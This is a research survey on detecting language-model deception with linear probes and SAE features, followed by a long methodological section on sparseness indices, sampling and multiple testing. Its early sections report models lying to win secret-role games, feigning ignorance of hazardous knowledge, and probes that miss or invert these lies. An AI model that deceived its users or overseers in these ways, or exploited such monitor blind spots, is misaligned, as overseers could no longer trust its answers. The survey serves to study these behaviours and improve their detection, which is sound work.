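In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied the type of lie, the layer, the type of probe and the representation. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four sets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models produced themselves.

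The table shows how well an ordinary linear probe ranks lies above honest replies, with a score of 0.5 being chance. The Mistral model has 24 billion parameters and the Gemma 2 model has 27 billion. The two Gemma columns compare dense residual stream activations with SAE features from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Test set | What counts as a lie | Mistral, 20% depth | Mistral, 66% depth | Gemma, dense | Gemma, SAE |
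|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Persuading the user of a falsehood about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

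The later layer gave higher scores on the first two sets but a much lower score on the third, so neither depth was best for every kind of lie. More complex probes did not solve the problem either. Averaged over the sets and both depths, the linear probe scored 0.47, a probe that could use products of coordinates scored 0.42, and a probe restricted to a plane meant to separate truth from negation scored 0.48.

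The score of 0.14 is more informative than one near chance. Reversing the probe's output would raise it to 0.86, so the probe does detect something that distinguishes these lies, but with the wrong sign. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the representation of a direct fabrication is inverted when a model falsely denies hazardous knowledge. A more mundane explanation is that such a denial resembles a cautious, honest refusal, and the probe has learned to associate that style with honesty. Moustafa and colleagues also say that the gap between their training and test data probably contributes.

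The models did contain information about whether a response was deceptive. The researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", supplied the answer "No", and trained a probe on half of each test set. At Mistral's later layer, these probes scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the other half. They read a different token from the ordinary probes, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the ordinary probes failed because of the direction they had learned from other lies.

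The type of lie in the training data also mattered, but no type was consistently best. At the later layer, training on fabrications was best for the Convincing Game, training on omissions was best for both harm-pressure sets, and leaving out DolusChat was best for Gender Secret. The mixture of all three types was never best at either depth. This is some evidence against one shared direction, which a varied training set should make easier to find. But the mixture was the same size as the single-type sets, so it had fewer examples of each type, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

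They also ran nullspace projection, and the scores stayed close to those of the ordinary probe (0.82 against 0.84 on the Convincing Game at the later layer). They think this suggests that the signal is partly distributed. Given the theorem about two-class labels, the result could equally mean that the method deletes a signal inefficiently.

Probes performed about as well on SAE features as on dense activations, with average scores across all seven probe types differing by less than 0.04 on every test set. Under harm pressure, where the paper suggests that SAE features help somewhat, they raise no score in the table by more than 0.01, although a few probes do detect more lies at a fixed threshold.

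Most of these scores are so close to chance that we can learn little from a tie. The probes trained on the test sets are a fairer comparison, and they also scored nearly the same, with 0.92 for both representations on the Convincing Game, and 0.79 for dense activations against 0.76 for SAE features on the last set. This still doesn't show that a few features are enough, because the probe could put weight on any number of the dictionary's 131,072 features.

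### Evidence for a smaller number

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked at individual SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". In the prompt, they described the model as an honest assistant, a dishonest one that had to answer incorrectly, or simply an assistant.

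In Llama, honest and neutral prompts produced similar average feature activations, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt produced a much larger shift, concentrated between layers 10 and 16. At each of three layers, Long and colleagues picked out the two features whose average activation changed most. One at layer 16 was active almost only under honest instructions, and one at layer 32 almost only under deceptive ones. They describe such features as a compact "honesty subspace".

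This is weaker evidence for a sparse code than it first appears. The two largest changes among about 128,000 features would look striking whether the other features changed a little or a lot. The same study found that the overlap between the sets of active features dropped sharply, so many other features changed too. The prompts also differed in wording, and a feature that responds to the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" would switch in the same way. The researchers did not test whether altering the features changed the answers.

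Two other studies find that a probe needs few dimensions. One of them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), reports that probes for whether an answer is correct worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions in all 11 models tested. In GPT-2, the probe's score fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32. *The Confidence Manifold* argues that extra dimensions would at worst be harmless if correctness were widely spread. That doesn't follow when labels are limited, because many weak signals can hurt a probe more through overfitting than they help it by adding information. Correctness is also a different concept from deception.

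Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a probe trained on roleplayed lies could detect other kinds using 8 to 15 dimensions, although they chose those dimensions using labelled examples of the other kinds. This is compatible with the earlier study that counted nearly 100 directions, which Yoo also worked on. That study measured how many directions a researcher can delete before every probe fails, and a single useful probe can work with fewer.

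### Instructed falsehood and strategic deception

Much of this evidence comes from models that were told to say something false. In strategic deception, a model says something false because it serves a goal, without being told to lie. Safety researchers worry more about strategic deception because if a model lied to pursue a goal of its own, the prompt would not show that it was lying.

Long and colleagues tested only falsehoods that the model was told to produce. Boxo and colleagues assigned the model an answer and asked it to be persuasive, and they caution that this may not capture true deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the model is told to persuade the user of something false in the Convincing Game and to keep a secret in Gender Secret, but it is not told to lie in the harm-pressure sets. The sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues collected were also uninstructed, but a model can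 agree with a user without any plan.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that a model invented to win a bluffing game. It measured the share of a prompt's activity that falls outside its eight strongest dimensions. In the game, this share was higher for the lie than for a truthful answer on all 24 facts tested in a 7B Qwen model and all 11 in Phi-3 mini. The game's instructions still required the model to make the user believe something false, so the model chose only the content of the lie.

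A higher share means that activity is more spread out during a lie, which is not the same as deception having many directions. A more complicated prompt could also raise the share. In a separate test on instructed lies, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying prompts, and the difference shrank but remained. However, the padding was a repeated "Note:", which adds length but little variety.

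*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to strategic deception. It placed each model at the decisive moment of a game with secret roles, when other players ask which side it is on and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only twice.

The researchers then examined SAE features that automatic labelling had linked to deception. In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

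These failures fit the idea that strategic deception is spread over many features, but they would also occur if the labels were wrong. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal may play no role when the model itself betrays someone. Unlabelled features did better in a second scenario, where their overall pattern separated replies that carried out an insider trade from replies that refused. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data, so the difference may only reflect the fact that one group of replies contained a trade.

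## The sparseness indices and where they disagree

Most of the studies of harm, refusal and deception chose a cutoff and counted the components above it. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers often use an index calculated from every value. An index needs no cutoff, but it has its own assumptions about what matters, and two common indices can rank the same two vectors in opposite orders.

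All the indices below use *N* non-negative values of *r*. The values can come from *N* units on one input (population sparseness) or from one unit on *N* inputs (lifetime sparseness).

| Index | Formula | All values equal | Only one value above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded fraction | share of values above a threshold | 1 or 0 | 1/*N* |
| Treves-Rolls (*a*) | (mean of *r*)² / mean of *r*² | 1 | 1/*N* |
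| Effective number | *Na* = (Σ*r*)² / Σ*r*² | *N* | 1 |
| Vinje-Gallant | (1 − *a*) / (1 − 1/*N*) | 0 | 1 |
| Hoyer | (√*N* − Σ*r*/√Σ*r*²) / (√*N* − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Gini | 1 − 2 Σ (*r*₍ₖ₎/Σ*r*)(*N* − *k* + ½)/*N* | 0 | 1 − 1/*N* |
| Kurtosis | Σ*r*⁴ / (Σ*r*²)² | 1/*N* | 1 |
| Entropy (*H*) | −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* = *r*/Σ*r* | ln *N* | 0 |

The thresholded fraction, *a*, the effective number and entropy fall as a vector becomes sparser, while the other four rise.

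In the Gini formula, *r*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th smallest value. Equivalently, the Gini index is the average gap between two randomly drawn values, divided by twice the mean. Economists use the same index to measure inequality of wealth. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) uses the kurtosis formula shown here, whereas the textbook version first subtracts the mean from every value. Entropy measures how evenly the total activity is spread across the units, and *e* raised to the power *H* gives a second kind of effective number.

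### Four indices that are really one

Four of these indices contain the same information. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Dividing by the square of the mean gives 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Therefore

*a* = 1 / (1 + CV²)

The effective number is *a* times *N*, and the Vinje-Gallant index rescales 1 − *a* so that it runs from 0 to 1. For the Hoyer index, Σ*r*/√Σ*r*² is the square root of the effective number, √(*Na*). Substituting this and dividing through by √*N* gives

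Hoyer = (1 − √*a*) / (1 − 1/√*N*)

All four indices therefore rank vectors of equal length in the same order, except that *a* and the effective number reverse it. So checking a Treves-Rolls result with the Hoyer index on such vectors adds no independent evidence.

The indices can take very different values on the same data. For the four values 3, 1, 0 and 0, *a* is 0.4, the effective number is 1.6, the Vinje-Gallant index is 0.80 and the Hoyer index is 0.74. Converting between them can change how sparse a result seems. For example, Reilly and colleagues found a median population sparseness of 0.63 in mice on the Vinje-Gallant index, which sounds fairly sparse but corresponds to an effective number of about 18 of their 46 cells.

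Average *a* and the average Hoyer index can also rank models differently, because the square root in the Hoyer index changes the weight of each vector. Suppose one model has *a* values of 0.01 and 0.49 on two inputs, and another has 0.20 on both. The second model is sparser by average *a*, which is lower (0.20 against 0.25). But the first has a higher average 1 − √*a* (0.60 against 0.55), so it is sparser by the average Hoyer index if the vectors are long.

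None of the four indices depends on exact zeros. *Hoyer's sparseness measure*, an explainer from the statistics-software company SAS, compares two vectors of six values. One has three equal values and three zeros, and its Hoyer index is 0.50. The other has one value of 0.9948 and five between 0.02 and 0.08, and its index is 0.87 even though it has no zeros.

*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) acknowledges that the Hoyer index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. More precisely, the formula for *a* shows that all four indices depend only on the CV, the spread relative to the mean. They therefore cannot distinguish a vector with a few enormous values from one with many moderately unequal values if both have the same CV.

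### Six criteria for a good index

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from Hugh Dalton's work on income inequality, which explains the names. The table shows each criterion applied to the vector (0, 1, 3, 5), for which *a* is 0.58 and the effective number is 2.3.

| Criterion | Change | Sparseness should | *a* becomes | Effective number becomes |
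|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move 1 from the largest value to the second smallest | Fall | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Scaling | Double every value | Stay the same | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Rising Tide | Add 0.5 to every value | Fall | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| Cloning | Add an identical copy of the whole vector | Stay the same | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| Bill Gates | Raise the largest value from 5 to 20 | Rise | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Babies | Add a zero | Rise | 0.46 | 2.3 |

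Hurley and Rickard found that only the Gini index met all six criteria, and that the Hoyer index failed only Cloning. Appending a copy of the vector in the table to itself lowers its Hoyer index from 0.48 to 0.37, because the formula contains the vector's length, *N*. Hurley and Rickard add that this failure is harmless when every vector has the same length.

Hurley and Rickard did not test the Treves-Rolls index, *a*, but it also meets all six criteria once its sign is reversed so that higher means sparser. A Robin Hood transfer reduces the sum of squares without changing the mean, so *a* rises. Scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so *a* stays the same. Adding a constant raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so CV falls and *a* rises. Cloning changes neither average, so *a* again stays the same. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure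 with the Robin Hood and Scaling properties also has the Bill Gates property, and that if it has Cloning too, it also has Babies.

Their later work supports this. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the version they published in 2009 lists two measures that pass, the Gini index and the "pq-mean". With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the pq-mean is −√*a*. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that a family of indices that includes 1 − √*a* also passes. They use these indices to decide how many weights to delete from a network.

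Two of the failures in the 2008 comparison also look like artefacts. One measure, √Σ*r*²/Σ*r*, is reported to fail Rising Tide. But it equals one over the square root of the effective number, and on Hurley and Rickard's own test vector (1, 3, 5) it falls from 0.657 to 0.637 when 0.5 is added to each value, as it should. Their Shannon entropy increases as a vector becomes more even, whereas a measure of sparseness should decrease. Computing *H* from shares of activity and using ln *N* − *H* instead gives a measure that meets all six criteria. Transfers and added constants make the shares more even, which lowers the index, and cloning adds ln 2 to both terms, which leaves it unchanged.

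*A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) constructs a family of measures that pass all six tests, including the Gini index. The tests rule out some bad choices, such as a raw sum of activity, but leave many indices that can disagree with one another.

These criteria also rule out some useful indices. The effective number fails Cloning and Babies because it counts active units, and that count should double when a network is duplicated and stay the same when silent units are added. The thresholded count passes only Babies in Hurley and Rickard's comparison, yet it can be the only index that measures what a researcher wants to know.

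### Ten strong units on a weak background

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. On a harmful request, ten have an activity of 10 and the other 990 have an activity of 0.1. Now suppose the 990 rise to 0.5 while the ten stay at 10.

| Index | Others at 0.1 | Others at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share above a threshold of 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Treves-Rolls (*a*) | 0.039 | 0.28 |
| Effective number | 39 | 284 |
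| Vinje-Gallant | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Hoyer | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Gini | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Effective number from entropy | 197 | 719 |
| Effective number from squared values | 10.2 | 15.6 |
| Textbook kurtosis | 98 | 98 |

In the second case, the same ten units still stand out, each 20 times as active as any unit outside the ten. But the effective number has risen from 39 to 284, and the Gini index has dropped to a value that normally indicates a fairly even distribution.

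These indices are working correctly. They measure how evenly activity is shared, and the 990 weak units went from half of the total activity before the change to 83% after it. That background activity matters to someone studying how much energy a brain uses, but it mostly gets in the way of finding the units that carry harm.

Squaring the values first reduces the influence of the background. The effective number from squared values, (Σ*r*²)²/Σ*r*⁴, is one over the kurtosis in the first table, and it stays close to ten in both cases. The textbook kurtosis does not change, because subtracting the mean removes a constant background.

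When Hurley and Rickard scored vectors of ones and zeros with a growing share of zeros, kurtosis barely moved until nearly all the values were zero. Kurtosis can also violate the Robin Hood criterion. Changing the vector (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the two smaller values more equal, but the kurtosis in the first table rises from 0.656 to 0.659 because the largest value now makes up slightly more of the sum of squares.

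The thresholded fraction gives the right answer here only because of where the threshold is set. At a threshold of 0.05, every unit would count as active in both cases. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) describes this disagreement for simulated visual cells. If a few units respond strongly and many respond weakly, a Treves-Rolls measure indicates a sparse code, while the share of completely inactive units indicates a dense one.

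### When the background determines the index

Magyar and Collins show that the problem becomes extreme when strong responses are rare. Suppose that a proportion *α* of responses are strong, with mean *r*₁ and standard deviation *s*₁. The rest are background, with mean *r*₀ and standard deviation *s*₀. The Treves-Rolls index is then

*a* = [(1 − *α*)*r*₀ + *αr*₁]² / [(1 − *α*)(*r*₀² + *s*₀²) + *α*(*r*₁² + *s*₁²)]

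As *α* approaches zero, every term with *r*₁ or *s*₁ disappears, leaving *r*₀²/(*r*₀² + *s*₀²), or 1/(1 + CV²) for the background alone. In this limit, the index does not depend on the strong responses, even if they are easy to recognize.

The next table keeps the background at exactly 0.5 and the strong responses at 10, and makes the strong responses progressively rarer.

| Share of strong responses | *a* |
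|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 |

Below about 5%, the index moves in the wrong direction. A population in which one unit in 10,000 responds strongly looks almost perfectly dense.

The strong responses have to be rarer than Magyar and Collins suggest before their effect on *a* is negligible. Their condition is that *α* be much smaller than *r*₀/*r*₁, which is 0.05 in this example. That is enough for the numerator, but the denominator contains *r*₁², so *α* must also be much smaller than (*r*₀/*r*₁)², or 0.0025. At *α* = 0.005, a tenth of *r*₀/*r*₁, *a* is only 0.40, whereas the background alone would give 1.

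If the background is constant and all strong responses are the same size, *a* also has a minimum of 4*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*)², where *ρ* = *r*₀/*r*₁, whatever the value of *α*. For a background of 0.1 and strong responses of 10, the minimum is 0.039. The effective number of 39 in the example of 1,000 units is therefore the lowest possible for any number of strong units, and it would be wrong by a factor of four as an estimate of how many units stand out.

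Background activity may explain some of the disagreement about how sparsely brain cells respond. Magyar and Collins cite an average Treves-Rolls index of 0.34 for certain cells in the monkey hippocampus, which is hundreds of times the response rate they estimated for most human hippocampal cells. Background activity with a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean would produce an index of 0.34 without any strong responses.

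The same problem can affect language models. Most neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B have some small activity on any given token. If ten of the 14,336 neurons respond strongly to harm, they are 0.07% of the layer, and modest background activity in the rest could outweigh their response.

### What a random direction scores

An index value means little without a reference point. For directions in the residual stream, the natural reference is a random direction, whose coordinates behave like independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero.

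About half the coordinates are negative, so we have to use their magnitudes. The average magnitude of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* uses this constant to scale a sparseness index for sensory signals, so that a Gaussian signal always scores −1. Squaring the constant gives *a* = 2/π, or about 0.64. The other indices follow, calculated here for the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B.

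| Index | Random direction | Same direction with one outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Treves-Rolls (*a*) | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Effective number | about 2,600 | about 800 |
| Hoyer | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gini | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Effective number from squared values | about 1,365 | 2 |

In 4,096 dimensions, random directions nearly always have an *a* between 0.62 and 0.65, so the value for a harm direction is informative only if it is clearly outside that range. Such a value would indicate that the direction is unusually aligned with the model's coordinates or that some coordinates are larger than others.

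For Gaussian weights, using squares instead of magnitudes lowers the count by almost half. The average fourth power of a Gaussian weight is 3 times the squared variance, so the effective number computed from squares is *N*/3. Squares are a natural choice for a direction because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each is that coordinate's share of the squared length. But magnitudes are just as common. The study of an assistant's trust in its user computed its effective number of layers from the lengths of the vectors without squaring them. Squaring would have given a lower number unless all the lengths were equal.

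The Gini index also conflicts with the other indices when random directions are compared with some other vectors. The Treves-Rolls index rates the earlier vector, with ten units at 10 and 990 at 0.5, as much sparser than 1,000 random Gaussian magnitudes (0.28 against 0.64). The effective number, Vinje-Gallant and Hoyer indices necessarily give the same ranking. The Gini index rates the random magnitudes as sparser (0.41 against 0.16).

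This is because Gini compares pairs of units. In the vector with ten strong units, 98% of randomly drawn pairs are two identical weak units, which count as perfectly equal. The squares in the Treves-Rolls formula give the ten strong units much more influence. Both indices meet all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria, so the criteria can't be used to choose between them. Gini is less useful here for finding a handful of units that carry a concept.

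### Outlier coordinates

Gini does better in the last column of the table, where one of the 4,096 coordinates has a magnitude of 100 standard deviations and the others are unchanged. This represents a pattern found in many language models, where a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest on nearly every input.

That single coordinate reduces *a* from 0.64 to 0.20, and reduces the effective number computed from squared values from 1,365 to 2. The Gini index hardly changes, because only one unit in 4,096 is different. If the outlier has nothing to do with harm, a researcher who relied on squared values would report a very sparse code for harm, when the sparseness is a property of the model's scale.

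The Scaling criterion does not prevent this, because it only concerns multiplying every value by the same number. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation over a broad sample of text helps, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and may be mostly noise. A simple check is to compute the index with and without the few largest coordinates.

Neurons have a similar problem of scale. A neuron with a large activation and a short output vector may matter less than one with a small activation and a long output vector. Multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector makes the values more comparable.

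### Negative activations

Nearly all the formulas assume that activity cannot be negative. This holds for firing rates, but not for coordinates in the residual stream or neuron activations in Llama models, which can have either sign.

If half the units have an activity of 1 and half have −1, the mean activity is zero, so the Treves-Rolls index is zero even though every unit is equally active. For nonnegative activities, the index is never below 1/*N*, its value when only one unit is active. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* avoids this cancellation of positive and negative activities by using the absolute value of each response, and the Hoyer index uses magnitudes by definition.

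Absolute values work well when zero means "no activity". But a neuron might usually have an activation of 2 and drop to 0 on harmful requests. The drop would then carry the information about harm, yet an index based on absolute values would treat the neuron as uninvolved. Subtracting the neuron's usual activation fixes this, but the index then measures how many units change rather than how many are active.

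### Which vector to score

Hoyer points out in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that one cannot say in general which part of a representation should be sparse. For example, a doctor may assume that most diseases are rare but that each causes many symptoms. Under these assumptions, each patient has a sparse list of diseases, while each disease has a dense list of symptoms.

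For a concept in a language model, a sparseness index can be applied to at least three quantities: the raw activity on one input, the contrast in average activity between two sets of inputs, and the effect of each component on the behaviour. In the invented five-neuron example below, the effect is how much each neuron's change in activity adds to a refusal score.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Effective number |
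|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on harmful requests | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Activity on harmless requests | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Contrast | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Effect on refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 |

For the same model and requests, the same formula gives nearly five neurons, three neurons or about one for harm, depending only on the vector it is applied to. Raw activity includes neurons 1 and 2, which respond to everything. The contrast removes them but keeps neuron 3, which distinguishes harmful requests without affecting refusal.

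Raw activity is the weakest choice for most safety questions. A contrast is better for studying where a model represents harm, and an effect is better for studying what its refusals depend on.

Contrasts still have the background problem, because averages over a limited number of prompts always contain some noise. Suppose that ten of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer really differ by 1 between harmful and harmless requests, and the measured differences for the rest are only noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The effective number of neurons is then about 3,600, or 25 if computed from squared values. A threshold of five standard deviations of the noise would recover the correct ten.

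A scale-free index also can't show that a contrast contains no real difference. If no neuron differs between the two sets of prompts, the contrast consists only of Gaussian noise, and *a* will be about 0.64 however small the measured differences are. For a vector of exact zeros, the ratio is undefined. Diao and colleagues note that such a vector can be considered sparse, because it has no important values, or dense, because its values are evenly distributed. Any report that gives an index for a contrast or an effect should therefore also give the size of that contrast or effect.

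An effective number treats scores as shares of a total, but causal effects measured by separate ablations need not sum to the effect of ablating all the components together. Some effects will also be negative, because some components work against refusal. Taking absolute values includes these components in the count, which is reasonable for studying the mechanism but misleading if the aim is only to find what produces refusals.

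The choice between population and lifetime sparseness matters for contrasts and effects too. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 simulated cells on photographs with a standard learning rule. Each cell became selective, but most learned to respond to the same few features. In the extreme case, 1,000 identical units would all respond to the same 1% of inputs. Each would have a lifetime *a* of 0.01, which looks very sparse, but the population *a* on those inputs would be 1 because every unit would be equally active. Measuring how many units carry harm on a given request therefore requires population sparseness.

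### What each index is fit for

Zylberberg and DeWeese note that researchers use "sparse" both to compare two networks and to describe one network on its own. Indices are better suited to comparison. An index can support the claim that harm is sparser than sarcasm in a given layer if the two vectors come from the same units and the same kind of measurement. Calling harm sparse on its own requires a reference value, such as the index of a random direction or of the difference between two arbitrary sets of harmless prompts.

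The thresholded fraction is the best choice when strong responses are clearly separate from the background, because it then measures most directly how many units stand out. The threshold should depend on how much each unit varies on ordinary inputs, and the fraction should stay about the same over a reasonable range of thresholds. If the fraction changes steadily as the threshold moves, there is no distinct group of units to count.

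When there is no obvious gap, the effective number is more suitable, especially for contributions to a direction or a behaviour. Its scale is intuitive, and unlike *a* it does not change when a dictionary gains features that are never active. Researchers should specify whether they used magnitudes or squares, and preferably give both results. A large difference between the two, such as 284 and 15.6 in the earlier example, is a sign that there are a few strong units among many weak ones.

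The Vinje-Gallant and Hoyer indices add little to *a* beyond a scale from 0 to 1, but they are convenient for comparisons with the neuroscience literature. For instance, *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* treats a Vinje-Gallant index of 0 as a dense code and 1 as a local one. Vinje-Gallant is safer for small samples because its correction for length is about 2% with 46 units, compared with about 15% for Hoyer.

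The Gini index works well for comparing layers or models of different sizes, and for cases where a few outlier coordinates would dominate any index based on squares. It is poor at detecting a few strong units among many weak ones. Entropy is even more sensitive to weak activity, so it is useful mainly when small contributions matter and the researcher has good reason to believe they are not noise.

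Kurtosis works as a quick screen for rare, extreme values in a large set of units. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) finds that it is better at distinguishing between very sparse vectors than between moderately sparse ones, and a single outlier can determine its value. A high score is a reason to look at the individual units, especially to check whether those with the largest values respond specifically to harm or to all inputs.

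## Errors from sampling and selection

Even a suitable sparseness index will be wrong if researchers calculate it from too few inputs, or from units they picked for their high scores. Having too few inputs is a bigger problem in neuroscience, because a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures. Interpretability researchers can run as many prompts as they like, but selection is a bigger problem for them because they search hundreds of thousands of neurons at once.

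### Too few inputs

A neuron that responds to 0.1% of inputs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of not responding to any of 100 inputs. Finding no response in 100 inputs rules out only response rates above about 3%, because a neuron with a 3% rate would still produce that result about 5% of the time. In general, finding no response in *n* inputs puts the rate below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing that a rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs.

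When a very selective neuron does respond, a small sample overestimates its response rate. One response in 100 inputs gives an estimate of 1%, even if the true rate is 0.1%. The Treves-Rolls index has the same limit, because its lowest possible value over *n* inputs is 1/*n*. Reporting only the neurons that responded also makes the typical neuron look less selective than it is. In the hippocampal counts that Magyar and Collins analysed, the 175 units that responded at all responded to 1.8% of the pictures on average, nearly seven times the average for all 1,194 units.

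The remedy for a language model is to use more prompts, but they have to be varied. A neuron that responds to one harmful prompt in 500 would respond to none of the prompts in a set of 200 about two-thirds of the time. Fifty rewordings of one request don't count as 50 independent inputs, because the neuron will probably respond to nearly all of them or nearly none. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related measurements as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers contained this mistake and another 36% may have.

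### Averages over different kinds of unit

Pooling observations across many neurons helps when there are few inputs. A thousand neurons and 100 prompts give 100,000 observations, enough to measure an average response rate of 0.1% fairly well, but that average can hide differences in rate between neurons.

Two layers of 1,000 on-off neurons can have the same average response rate but differ in how responses are spread across neurons. If every neuron in layer A responds to 1% of prompts, while in layer B ten neurons respond to 91% and the other 990 respond to 0.1%, the average rate is about 1% in both. The number of silent neurons reveals the difference. After 100 prompts, about 370 neurons in layer A have never responded, compared with about 900 in layer B. The two-population model of hippocampal cells is based on the same kind of evidence.

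Layer B also shows that lifetime and population values can differ. A typical prompt activates about 1% of the neurons, but the median neuron responds to only 0.1% of the prompts. The two measures still have the same mean, about 1%, as they must for on-off units.

A population value also needs a fair sample of units, while a lifetime value needs a fair sample of inputs. For example, if a researcher drops the 900 silent neurons from layer B, the share of neurons active on a typical prompt rises from 1% to nearly 10%, but the lifetime value of each remaining neuron stays the same.

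### Selectivity in image networks

Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that the same unit can be selective by one measure and unselective by another. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

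One popular measure, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and finds the largest share that belongs to a single category. Another compares the unit's mean activation for its preferred category, *μ*₁, with its mean for all other images, *μ*₂:

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

One unit looked like a detector of monarch butterflies on both measures. Monarchs made up 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. It scored 0.92 on the second measure, which means that monarchs activated it about 24 times as strongly as other images did on average.

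But those 59 images were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 other monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was low enough to catch most monarchs, about 99% of the images above it showed something else. Only one image in 580 was a monarch, so even a modest false-positive rate produced far more false positives than correct detections.

No unit came close to the strictest standard, under which every image of a category activates the unit more than any image outside the category does. For the best unit, 8% of the category's images did so. This negative result is more credible because Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, was one of the researchers, and his earlier work had found fully selective units in small networks trained to remember several words at once.

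Calling a unit a "harm neuron" requires both precision (how reliably a strong response indicates the category) and hit rate (how often the category produces a response).

### Hundreds of thousands of tests

If a researcher tests 400,000 neurons at the 0.001 significance level, about 400 will pass by chance even if none is related to harm. If 500 neurons pass, most of them are probably false positives, but if 20,000 pass, only about 2% are.

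The Bonferroni correction, the strictest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 400,000 neurons and an overall level of 0.05, each neuron would need a p-value below 0.000000125. This keeps the chance of any false positive under 5%, but it also misses many weak but real effects.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

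*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k*/*m*) × 0.05

and accepts the first *k* neurons. To accept 1,000 of 400,000 neurons, the 1,000th p-value must be at most 0.000125. About 50 useless neurons would fall below that by luck, which is 5% of 1,000.

These corrections assume that the p-values are right. A good check is to repeat the whole search on data that can't contain a real effect. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding brain cells that respond to particular behaviours, pairs one mouse's brain activity with another mouse's behaviour and counts how many cells still pass. For a language model, the equivalent is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels and search again.

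### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose units and to measure how good they are. Suppose 400,000 neurons produce only noise. A researcher records them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, picks the 20 that happen to be most active on the harmful ones, and adds up their activity. The total will classify those 200 prompts with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on new prompts will be 50%.

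Choosing a region with one comparison can bias a different comparison made on the same data. In a brain-imaging simulation from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, researchers chose a region because it was more active in condition A than in condition D. They then compared A with condition B, which they had simulated to be identical to A. The region still showed a difference at *p* < 0.01, because the selection had favoured places where noise raised the activity in A. When they chose the region using independent data, the false difference disappeared.

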